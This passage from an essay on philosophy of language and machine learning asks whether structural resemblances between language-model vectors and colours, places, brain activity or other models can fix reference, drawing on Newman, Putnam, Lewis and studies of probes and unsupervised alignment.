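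Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. An interpretation must *conform* to the constraint, which is different from making a sentence about the constraint true. If causal connections limit reference, then an interpretation on which "Aberdeen" refers to Leeds is wrong because people's use of the name doesn't have the right connection with Leeds. Reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change what the name is causally connected to.

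Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, argued that Putnam's answer seems so hard to escape because of the rules of debate. A sceptic can meet any proposed constraint by asking what gives the words of the proposal their meaning, and can ask the same about every further answer. The defender can't win on those terms, even if the first answer was correct. Lewis also found a more serious mistake in Putnam's view that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". On that view, a constraint would have to get its force from something people say or think, which would indeed be more theory. Lewis concluded that people don't decide how the reference of their words is settled.

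The distinction seems right, and Putnam needs it too. He allowed that someone who claimed to grasp things by supernatural intuition would escape the argument, and objected only that the claim was scientifically disreputable. Lewis asked why a sixth sense should connect us with a cat any better than holding it does. The word "intuits" is as easy to reinterpret as "causes". If a supernatural connection could work without first being described in words of fixed meaning, a natural one could too.

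But the reply shows only that if a constraint is in force, reinterpreting its description doesn't remove it. Lewis thought one was in force because our words plainly refer to things in a fairly determinate way. That is hard to dispute for English, whose speakers start out sure that "Aberdeen" doesn't refer to Leeds. His reason doesn't help with the vectors in a language model, because whether they refer determinately is the question at issue.

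The same limit applies to van Fraassen's reply, in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*. He thinks the puzzle has force only if we treat our own language as an alien one. English speakers have no real question about whether "Aberdeen" refers to Aberdeen. But people who study a network's activations are in the position of someone facing an alien language, because the vectors are not their own language.

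### Natural properties

Lewis looked for the constraint in the referents. He didn't favour a causal constraint, partly because he thought that causal connections matter to reference mostly through what people have in mind, as when someone thinks of a person as the one from whom a name came down to her. Gary Merrill had suggested in 1980, without endorsing the idea, that Putnam's opponents should appeal to an objective structure of properties and relations in the world. The University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month September 2018* (2018) describes a letter from October 1978 in which Lewis was already discussing this idea with Merrill.

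Lewis held that there is a relation for every set of ordered pairs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, and Newman's proof depends on this view. But he thought that only a few properties and relations mark real similarities, and he called these natural. Mass and electric charge are his standard examples. The property of belonging to a random assortment of things is at the other extreme. "Green" falls in between, as does the less natural "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue.

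Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that science already needs a distinction between natural properties and relations and the rest. When physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they found a natural property that some neutrinos have and others lack. They can't have discovered merely that some neutrinos belong to sets that exclude others, because that was obvious in advance. Lewis also used natural properties to explain what makes a regularity a law and which events are causes. If he is right, physicists find out which relations are natural as they find out the laws, and Newman was too quick to call a basic distinction between relations absurd.

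In the simplest version of the reply, a predicate can refer only to a natural property or relation. If there are few of these, there may be no permitted interpretation that makes a given theory true, so a theory can be consistent and still false. Lewis thought this version too strict, since people had words for cats and sticks long before they had words for the properties of quarks. He proposed instead that properties are more or less "eligible" as referents. A property is less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the perfectly natural ones, and the correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of its referents against the truth of the theory. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism, because natural properties are supposed to attract reference.

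The reply deals well with the interpretation in the table above. "North of" would have to stand for the order Leeds, Dover, Aberdeen, and the only familiar relation that gives this order is reverse alphabetical order, which concerns the towns' names rather than the towns themselves. But if "Aberdeen" and "Dover" exchange referents while "Leeds" keeps its own, "north of" must relate Dover to Leeds, Dover to Aberdeen and Leeds to Aberdeen, so it stands for *south of*, which is exactly as natural as *north of*. Lewis's constraint doesn't favour the usual interpretation over this one. "Is on the coast" doesn't rule out the swap either, because it applies to both Aberdeen and Dover.

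A richer theory would help. If it also contains "has more people than", the exchange forces that phrase to stand for a relation that again puts the cities in the order Leeds, Dover, Aberdeen, and no such relation is comparably natural. So the restriction to natural relations narrows down the pairings only if the theory uses enough of them that no single exchange turns each into another equally natural one. Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, since undetached parts of rabbits, which Quine suggested as another possible referent for a word we would translate as "rabbit", may be hardly less eligible than rabbits.

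Lewis applied the same idea to thought, where the evidence is what a person's internal states do. Suppose we interpret someone by assigning a probability and a desirability to each way the world might be, and the interpretation fits if it makes her behaviour reasonable given her evidence. Now take two possible worlds where her evidence and behaviour are the same, but in one of them everything out of her sight is horrible. We can swap the numbers assigned to these two worlds without affecting the fit, and so credit her with a strong desire for the horrible one. Lewis concluded that the causal roles of her states can't settle their content alone, and that there must also be a presumption in favour of reasonable attitudes with eligible contents.

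Lewis gave the same answer to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. Suppose someone has only ever worked with small numbers. Kripke asked what makes it true that she intends to add when she sees a plus sign, rather than to "quadd", which gives the same results as adding until a number exceeds some limit and after that always gives 5. Her past answers fit both. Lewis held that she intends to add because adding larger numbers really is going on in the same way. Russell could say something similar about overlap. People are acquainted with overlap among their percepts. Countless relations fit those examples but differ on unperceived events, and overlap would be the natural one.

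This reply requires a commitment that many philosophers reject. Van Fraassen calls it "anti-nominalism", the belief that classes are real and that the world itself divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Measuring eligibility by length of definition also raises a technical problem, because the length depends on the starting vocabulary. Lewis had noticed this problem for scientific laws. A specially invented predicate can compress a complete theory of the world into a single short axiom, so he required the starting vocabulary to name only perfectly natural properties.

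J. R. G. Williams (2005) argued that, as a theory of meaning, the proposal isn't ad hoc, because it follows from three ideas with independent support, but that it has severe limitations. Drobňák answers that comparisons of naturalness work properly as long as all the rival interpretations are defined from the same fundamental properties and relations. That condition is hard to meet, because anyone using it to decide between two interpretations must already have a common list of fundamental properties and be able to define both sets of referents from it. Nobody can yet do this for words such as "town" or "cat".

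Each of these proposals adds something that a diagram of dots and lines leaves out, such as an experience of the relation or a real similarity between the things it joins. A reply to Newman succeeds only if something other than the structure limits which relations or pairings count. The limit must actually hold, because a mere description of it is open to Putnam's reinterpretation. It must also exclude some of the alternatives, which the familiar relations among three towns failed to do.

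## Is the resemblance measured in language models free in Newman's sense?

Researchers who compare a language model with something outside it usually choose a relation on each side before they look for a match, and they decide which vector goes with which thing. Newman's construction needs neither choice, because it starts from any pairing and defines a relation to suit it. Two papers disagree about how much this difference matters. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reviewed evidence that the layout of models' vectors for colours and places matches that of the colours and places themselves. They concluded that the match alone can't make the vectors refer to anything, because mappings between two sets of objects are "trivial to find". Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues quoted this passage in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural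 Response Measurements* (2023) and replied that the mapping they had found was far from trivial. To judge between them, we need to know what the experimenters measured and how much they could adjust.

### Colour words

Coelho Mollo and Millière, and also Williams, cite an early test on colour that used models far smaller than today's. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared vectors for English colour words with positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space whose distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The target therefore already depends on human vision. They positioned each word using a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 standard colour chips. The position of "violet", for example, is the average position of the chips that people called violet. They kept the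 18 most common words and computed a vector for each by averaging over 366 simple sentences, using the same sentences for every colour.

They then compared the two spaces by representational similarity analysis, the method that Cowley and colleagues applied to states of water and temperatures. Eighteen words make 153 pairs. Any two of these pairs, such as red with orange and red with green, are in the same order in both spaces if the pair with the more similar vectors also has the more similar colours. The score, Kendall's τ, is the share of such comparisons in which the order is the same minus the share in which it is reversed.

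BERT, one of the three models, scored 0.24 in its best layer and averaged 0.19 across layers. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.24 means about 62% of the comparisons agreed, so the match is real but loose. FastText, a much simpler word-embedding model, did almost as well at 0.23.

These scores could have been zero, and in some conditions they were. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the words, no model showed a significant correlation. When they gave the models bare colour words without a sentence, the average across layers was close to zero for BERT, though its best layer still showed some match. The match was also closer for words that people often use to modify nouns than for words that mostly occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army", which don't describe a colour. This difference makes sense if descriptions produce the match.

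Abdou and colleagues reported a second result that looks much stronger. They fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB and tested it on chips left out of the fitting. With the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, the map explained 76% to 78% more of the variation in colour than a map fitted to shuffled chips. But much of this may come from the people who named the chips, because each chip's vector was an average of the vectors of the words people had used for it. A chip that half the people called blue and half called green got a vector midway between those for "blue" and "green".

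Suppose we replaced the model's 18 vectors with 18 arbitrary ones that are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map could still recover how many people had used each word for a chip from that chip's average vector, and those numbers are a good guide to the chip's colour, even for a chip left out of the fitting. The shuffled control would not detect this, because giving the chips new colours also breaks the link between their colours and their names. Vectors made from raw co-occurrence statistics scored 70% to 72%, only a little below the language models, which fits this explanation. The lower score from the similarity analysis is therefore better evidence about the models.

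### Words in a model and in the brain

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between language models and human brains. They used two sets of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow in the brain. In one, eight people read part of a Harry Potter book, and in the other, 19 people listened to stories. Blood flow changes too slowly to show a separate response to each word, so the researchers estimated each response with a weighted average of the scans from around the time the word occurred. This gave them a list of numbers for each word to compare with the word's list from each of 14 language models, which ranged from 4.4 million to 30 billion parameters.

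One of their three methods was Procrustes alignment. After trimming the longer lists so that both kinds had the same length, they looked for the rotation R, possibly with a mirror reflection, that brings the brain vectors X as close as possible to the model's vectors Z for the same words:

minimise ‖RX − Z‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition on the right means that R can turn the whole cloud of brain vectors but can't change the distances or angles between them. The researchers found R from about 950 known pairs. They then used it to rotate the brain vector for a word outside those pairs, and checked whether the right word was among the ten nearest vectors in the model.

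In the best cases, the correct word was among the ten guesses for about 25% of words. The authors put chance at under 1%, which is correct for the Harry Potter data, where ten random guesses from a vocabulary of 1,291 words succeed 0.77% of the time. For the other dataset, which has only 381 words, chance is 2.62%. The fastText vectors reached about 6% on both datasets. Larger models did better in all three model families the authors tested.

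Li and colleagues argue that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation exists with the right structure. They compare two particular relations, "is a nearest neighbour of" among the model's vectors and "is a nearest neighbour of" among the brain's. They say these are actually the same relation, and Newman himself proposed this as a remedy.

They are right that Newman exempted claims about a definite relation, such as causal proximity, but wrong that he required the same relation on both sides. To explain shared structure, he compared people who are acquainted with each other to dots joined by lines, and he stressed that the two relations needn't be alike in quality. It is also doubtful that the relations in the brain study are the same. The formula for closeness is the same, but one set of numbers records blood flow and the other records a program's arithmetic. The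 argument doesn't need the relations to be the same, since it is enough that the researchers specified both.

Li and colleagues also credit Carnap with the idea that a structural similarity can ground content if the relations play a role in how the system operates. Carnap's condition was different, since his founded relations were those that people can experience. The brain study didn't test how the model uses its features, so it doesn't show whether the relations play such a role.

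Li and colleagues are correct on the central point, though. When the two relations and the pairing are all fixed, nothing guarantees a match, and most other pairings would give a much worse one. A rotation can't produce a match either. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some mapping between any two sets of equal size is easy to find, but that doesn't make the one Li and colleagues reported easy to find.

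Their conclusion doesn't depend on that. They claim that a mapping is not sufficient for reference, and a surprising mapping may be as insufficient as an easy one. They also argue that connecting one kind of representation to another leaves open how either is connected to the world. A match between a model's vectors and brain activity is a connection of this kind, so even a perfect score would not settle what the brain activity is about.

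### The pairing and the choice of target

In these experiments, the pairing comes from people's ability to read. Researchers pair a pattern of blood flow with the model's vector for "Potter" because the person in the scanner was reading that word. They pair a region of colour space with the vector for "violet" because English speakers called the colour chips in that region violet. The tests take these pairings as given and show that, under them, the relations among the items match better than chance.

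The condition matters because a match can be better than chance even when an enormous number of other pairings fit equally well. Eighteen colour words can be assigned to 18 colours in 18! ways, or about 6,400 trillion. If only one shuffled pairing in a thousand scored at least as well as the real one, the match would be highly significant, yet more than six trillion pairings would do as well or better. The score alone is therefore far from identifying which word goes with which colour, even if the match is not a coincidence. Whether a closer match could identify the pairing without any labels is a separate question.

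An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, shows how much a few labels can contribute. Patel and Pavlick gave language models small grid worlds made of text characters, with examples of how words such as "left" and "north" applied to them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words that had not been in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the worlds. A quarter-turn leaves the relations among the squares of a square grid unchanged, so those relations can't determine which way is north, and the examples had to do so.

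The researchers also choose the target relation. Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors with CIELAB, a space based on how colours look, where violet is close to purple and pink. If they had ordered the colours of the spectrum by wavelength instead, violet would have been at the opposite end from red, pink would have had no place, and the same vectors would have received a different score. CIELAB is the obvious choice for someone interested in colour vision, but the score measures how well the vectors fit the chosen target, and a good fit to one target doesn't exclude a good fit to others.

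Having many possible targets also restores some of the freedom that specifying the relations removed. A researcher who tests 100 unrelated targets, and accepts any match that would arise by chance once in 100 tries, should expect about one match by chance. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the target in advance or repeating the test on new items.

### How many places can a probe fit?

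A rotation preserves every distance, but many studies allow more flexible maps. In the best-known of these, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran a dataset of place and event names through the Llama 2 models and recorded the activations. They then fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or each event's date. They trained only the probes on this dataset, although Williams describes the language models themselves as trained on it.

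A linear probe predicts a number such as latitude from an activation vector (*x*₁, …, *x*_d) by a weighted sum:

predicted latitude = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d.

The weights and the constant *b* (the intercept) make *d* + 1 adjustable numbers. Each place with a known latitude gives one equation that these numbers must satisfy. If there are no more than *d* + 1 places, and their vectors are in general position, the equations have a solution whatever the latitudes are. "General position" here means that no vector lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others.

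Suppose a tiny model has two-dimensional activations, with Aberdeen at (0, 0), Leeds at (1, 0) and Dover at (0, 1). Their latitudes are about 57, 54 and 51 degrees. The probe 57 − 3*x*₁ − 6*x*₂ gives all three exactly. If we swap the latitudes of Aberdeen and Dover, the probe 51 + 3*x*₁ + 6*x*₂ fits the false map just as well. With three towns and three adjustable numbers, a perfect fit is no evidence of how the model arranges the towns.

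The smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096-dimensional activations, so its probe, with an intercept, has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Fitting the probe to the latitudes of 500 places gives only 500 equations. If the vectors are in general position, infinitely many probes give every latitude exactly, with 4,097 − 500 = 3,597 degrees of freedom left over. The same is true for longitudes, and for latitudes that have been shuffled or replaced with arbitrary numbers. This is very close to Newman's construction, because the probe defines a relation among the vectors, "gets a higher predicted latitude than", and its weights are chosen so that this relation matches "is north of" among the places.

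Testing the probe on places that were not used to fit it avoids this problem. Suppose the tiny model puts Nottingham, which is at about 53 degrees, at (0.5, 0.5). The probe fitted to the true latitudes predicts 52.5, while the one fitted to the swapped latitudes predicts 55.5. The better prediction for one town could be luck, but there is no reason to expect a probe fitted to shuffled latitudes to do well on hundreds of new towns.

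Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names left out of the fitting. They also had many more names than the theorem allows for. The world dataset has 39,585, nearly five times the number of weights in even their largest probes. They fitted the probes with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so further limits what a probe can fit. The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.

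| Dataset | Names | R² on new names | Error on new names | Error when the whole group was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

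The last two columns are there because of a problem the authors noticed. A model might have a separate feature for each country and nothing that amounts to a map. Suppose it represents being in France, Japan and Brazil as three perpendicular directions, all equally far apart. A probe could give the France direction France's latitude, the Japan direction Japan's, and so on. It would then put every new French town near the middle of France and get a high score. The arrangement of the countries would have come entirely from the latitudes the researchers supplied, and an ordinary test on new names wouldn't detect this, because the researchers had used other French towns to fit the probe.

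Gurnee and Tegmark left out entire countries, states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years, one at a time. For each name, they measured the error as the proportion of other names whose predicted positions were closer to the correct answer than its own predicted position was, so guessing would score 0.5. For the world map, the error more than doubled but was still far below chance. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot. In New York City, performance on missing boroughs was close to guessing. For historical figures, the error hardly changed.

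The authors took this as weak evidence that the models have features for location, while the probes memorise how to convert them into human coordinates. They couldn't rule out features for groups larger than countries, such as continents, which would help place a missing country. The evidence seems better for dates. A missing century lies between others on a line, and a probe that had only learned a separate date for each century would have had no basis for placing the missing one.

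*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later applied a more flexible probe to two of these datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It covers 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The probe can predict the date or position itself, or find a smooth function of it that a weighted sum of the activations predicts well. The second option is useful for shapes like the ring of months, where no single direction runs from January to December.

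But it also makes part of the target adjustable. The functions of date are smooth curves joined at 280 points, and the functions of place use a grid of 40 by 80. With a target this flexible and thousands of weights to fit, a good fit to the training data would mean little. The study therefore keeps half of the names for testing. This controls for memorising individual names, but it does not solve the problem of group features if places from one state end up in both halves.

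### Control tasks

Another way to find out how much a probe contributes is to give it a task it can learn only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for grammar. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

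| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the flexible probe, a small neural network, could also learn nearly all of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about how the language model organises grammar. On another task, finding which word each word grammatically depends on, a flexible probe did slightly better with the random rule (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Shrinking the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels, which shows that a vector carries a lot of information about which word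 it belongs to.

Selectivity can also change how we compare a model's layers. In ELMo, the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may do better only because its vectors make the word easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because real language doesn't work like the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy there is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word. A probe might do badly on the control task and still be flexible enough to learn the real task by itself.

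*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract grammatical information. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Taken at face value, this gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the study had suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. A vector that identifies a word already contains the information needed to look up that word's random label.

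Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states from the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes did better than this second control in all 50 cases. Their average lead was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

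The same design would work for the world map. Researchers could move whole countries to random locations while keeping each country's towns together. A probe that used only country features would do about as well on the scrambled globe as on the real one, while a probe that used the model's own geography would do worse on the scrambled globe. Researchers could also shuffle towns within each country to test whether the probe can place them more precisely than knowing the country alone would allow.

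*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Whether this inference holds depends on which control the researchers used. If the control gives every name an unrelated random position, a probe that identifies only countries would still show high selectivity. That result would rule out memorising names, but it wouldn't show that the model has a map.

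### Maps with no restriction

Linear probes are already flexible enough to fit 500 arbitrary places. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map is unrestricted in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method requires more than a match between two static patterns, because researchers also change the network's activations and observe the effect.

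Consider a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers look for a part of its activations that might hold the result for the left pair. Suppose only the right pair matches in the current input, so the answer is "no". The researchers replace the value of that part with its value from another input, where the left pair does match. If that part does hold the left-pair result, the network should now answer "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

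The relevant part is seldom a distinct group of units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. They nearly always use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in the layer. The activations then contain all the information in the input, however scrambled, and an arbitrary map can gather whatever the algorithm uses into one coordinate. Another assumption is, roughly, that every possible output can be reached from some state of the layer. A sufficiently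 complicated map can then turn each altered state into one that produces the output the algorithm predicts.

Their experiments support this. They used a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John were in the kitchen, and John passed the salt to" with the right name. With unrestricted maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that cannot do the task. Without some limit on the map, then, a perfect score on this test doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm.

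The methods in this section differ mainly in this limit.

| Method | What researchers can adjust when fitting | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Nothing | Every similarity |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotation and reflection | Distances and angles |
| Linear probe | The weight of each dimension | Equal steps in the same direction remain equal |
| Unrestricted one-to-one map | Everything | Different states remain different |

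An unrestricted one-to-one map preserves only the number of states in a set, and Newman said that this number is all we can learn from the bare existence of a structure. His objection still applies to experiments on networks if the researchers can choose any map after deciding what they want to find.

The dilemma in the title is that no restriction is clearly the right one. Researchers who allow every map will always succeed, while those who allow only linear maps escape the theorem but may miss information the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. But they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the simplicity of the map may be evidence about the network even when the existence of a map is not.

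Requiring maps to be linear excludes most of the relations that Newman's construction would allow, as requiring relations to be natural does in Lewis's reply to Putnam. There is some reason to favour linear maps, because each layer of a network begins by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so information that a linear probe can read is also easy for the next layer to use. This is only a presumption, since networks also perform non-linear operations. For the map of the world, the restriction to linear probes makes little difference, since using a small neural network as the probe raised R² only from 0.911 to 0.926. Both kinds of probe needed thousands of place names with their coordinates before they could produce a map.

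## Can words be matched to things from structure alone?

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2023 that a computer can probably learn what words refer to from raw text alone, without the labelled examples that Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed. He thinks this is possible because the relations among words are so similar to the relations among things that only one way of matching them fits well. If he is right, Bender and Koller's octopus could work out which signal refers to coconuts without ever seeing one.

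### Søgaard's argument

Søgaard observes that people everywhere talk about much the same, fairly stable world. He argues that the statistics of which concepts occur together should therefore be similar across languages and in images, and that the word vectors of a model fitted to text will form nearly the same pattern as a vision system's vectors for the corresponding things. His evidence includes translation without dictionaries, the colour study by Abdou and colleagues (of which he was a co-author), and comparisons with brain activity. He adds that an algorithm can match two nearly isomorphic patterns without any labelled pairs, and that such a matching is all the grounding word meaning requires.

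He uses "reference" to mean a mapping from words to things, or to representations of things, such as the states of a camera or a brain. He contrasts this with knowing how words relate to one another, which most researchers agree a language model can learn. He considers only what a word means across conversations and leaves open how its reference is fixed on a particular occasion.

His main illustration is a radio tuned to a talk station. An engineer has fitted it with a language model and a single-pixel camera. The radio learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. After years of broadcasts, its vectors for colour words have nearly the same layout as the colours its camera registers. Søgaard argues that the radio can now match each word to a pixel value, although nobody has ever named a colour for it. He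 allows one exception, that the colour words might lie at equal distances on a sphere, but any symmetry would cause the same problem. For example, six evenly spaced hues in a ring would have 12 symmetries, like the six guests at the dinner table.

Søgaard also compared the language model BERT with a vision model, using a few labelled pairs to fit a linear map between them. For 68% of the test images, the right word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059. This is good evidence that the two spaces are similar, but it doesn't test whether anyone could match them without labels.

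### Matching by distances

An algorithm without labels can measure the distances within each set of items, then look for the pairing under which those distances agree best. Suppose a village has four bus stops along a straight road: the school at kilometre 0, the pub at 1, the church at 3 and the mill at 7. A model has learned four words of the villagers' language, *ba*, *do*, *ki* and *lu*, and its vectors for them lie on a line at 0, 1, 4 and 7. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the words with the stops, and the table compares three of them.

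| Pair of words | Distance between the words | With school, pub, church, mill | With pub, school, church, mill | With mill, church, pub, school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ba*, *do* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| *ba*, *ki* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| *ba*, *lu* | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| *do*, *ki* | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *do*, *lu* | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| *ki*, *lu* | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Sum of squared differences** | | **3** | **7** | **27** |

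The first pairing has the best score, 3. The second swaps the school and the pub, which are close together, so it scores nearly as well. The other 22 all score 27 or higher.

In symbols, let *d* be the distance between two words and *e* the distance between two stops. The algorithm looks for the pairing *f* that minimises

Σ ( *d*(*i*, *k*) − *e*(*f*(*i*), *f*(*k*)) )²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of words *i* and *k*. The Gromov–Wasserstein objective is a more general version that also allows an item to be divided among several partners. If P(*i*, *j*) is the share of item *i* that goes to item *j*, it is

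minimise Σ ( *d*(*i*, *k*) − *e*(*j*, *l*) )² P(*i*, *j*) P(*k*, *l*),

summed over all *i* and *k* in the first set and all *j* and *l* in the second. The shares for each item must add up to its full weight. When every share is all or nothing, P is an ordinary pairing and the two formulas agree, except that the second counts each pair twice. A pairing scores zero exactly when it is an isomorphism for the distances.

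Suppose the stops and the words are both at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Pairing them in order gives a score of zero, but so does pairing them in reverse, because the spacing is the same from both ends. No algorithm can choose between the two pairings from the distances. Moving the mill to kilometre 5 doesn't help if the words stay where they are, since both pairings then score 3. To break the tie, the words' spacing has to be irregular in the same way as the stops'.

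*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from a few items to continuous spaces of data. It proves that the matching between two models of the same data is unique if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no way of moving the points that preserves both the distances between them and how densely the data are spread. Data spread evenly over a sphere are the worst case, because every rotation is a symmetry. Concentrating the data around one point leaves only the rotations and reflections that keep this point fixed. A second, smaller concentration elsewhere leaves a single reflection, and a third, off the mirror plane, removes that too. The paper also proves that symmetric data are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change can break every symmetry, and once the data have none, a small enough change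 can't create one.

This supports Søgaard's confidence that exact ties will be rare. But the theorem assumes that both models encode the same data, and its distance measure comes from that data, so the models are guaranteed to share it. A language model and a camera have no such common measure. Syrota and colleagues also point out that some popular training methods push a model's vectors towards an even spread over a sphere, which is the most symmetric arrangement possible.

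Near-ties are a bigger practical problem than exact ones, because real structures match only roughly. Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, proved a useful bound. Let *E* be the mismatch between the two structures under the true pairing, and let *D* be the amount by which a structure changes when some of its items trade places. If the best-scoring pairing differs from the true one by such a trade, then

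*D* ≤ 2*E*.

So a wrong pairing can win only if the error disturbs the structure by no more than twice the mismatch. For the bus stops, swapping the school and the pub gives *D* = √4 = 2, while *E* = √3, or about 1.7. Since *D* is less than 2*E*, the bound doesn't rule out this error, although the true pairing happened to win.

### Text matched with text

The first striking success was in translation. Alexis Conneau and colleagues, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), began with separate word vectors for two languages and no dictionary. As *LNMap* (2020) explains, they trained two components against each other. One moves the first language's vectors into the second language's space by a linear map, which they kept close to a rotation. The other is trained to distinguish the moved vectors from the second language's own. When it can no longer do so, the map has aligned the two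 sets of vectors. They then refined the map by Procrustes alignment, using word pairs the map had produced. In the best case, the method found the correct translation for 83% of words. For English–Italian and English–Spanish, it did better than their comparison method, which learned from a dictionary.

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) reported limits to this result. The method performed much worse for some languages in which words take many forms, when the texts in the two languages came from different domains, and when different algorithms had produced the vectors. Success correlated almost perfectly with a measure of how similar the two structures were. A small hint, such as words spelled the same in both languages, made the method more reliable. The failure with different domains matters for Søgaard's later argument because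 it suggests that the structure depends on what people chose to write about as well as on the world.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did the same for embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They gave two models a million passages each, with none in common, and trained a network called vec2vec to translate vectors from one model's space into the other's. Training rewarded translations that looked like genuine vectors, returned to their starting point when translated back, and preserved the similarities between passages. When the researchers dropped the last requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

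In tests on batches of 8,192 new passages, vec2vec translated vectors between five text-only models. The translated vector was closest to the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Some pairs were easy because the models were built on the same underlying network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. Unrelated models' untranslated vectors matched almost nothing. Vec2vec was somewhat less accurate for these pairs, but it still found the right passage at least 82% of the time.

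Matching did not always work. A plain Gromov–Wasserstein search scored close to zero on the unrelated models, even though it had the advantage of vectors for the same passages from both models. For one unrelated pair, only three of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Accuracy for one pair was 82% and 84% in the two directions on ordinary passages, but 1% on medical records. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned from captioned images as well as text, accuracy ranged from zero to 72%.

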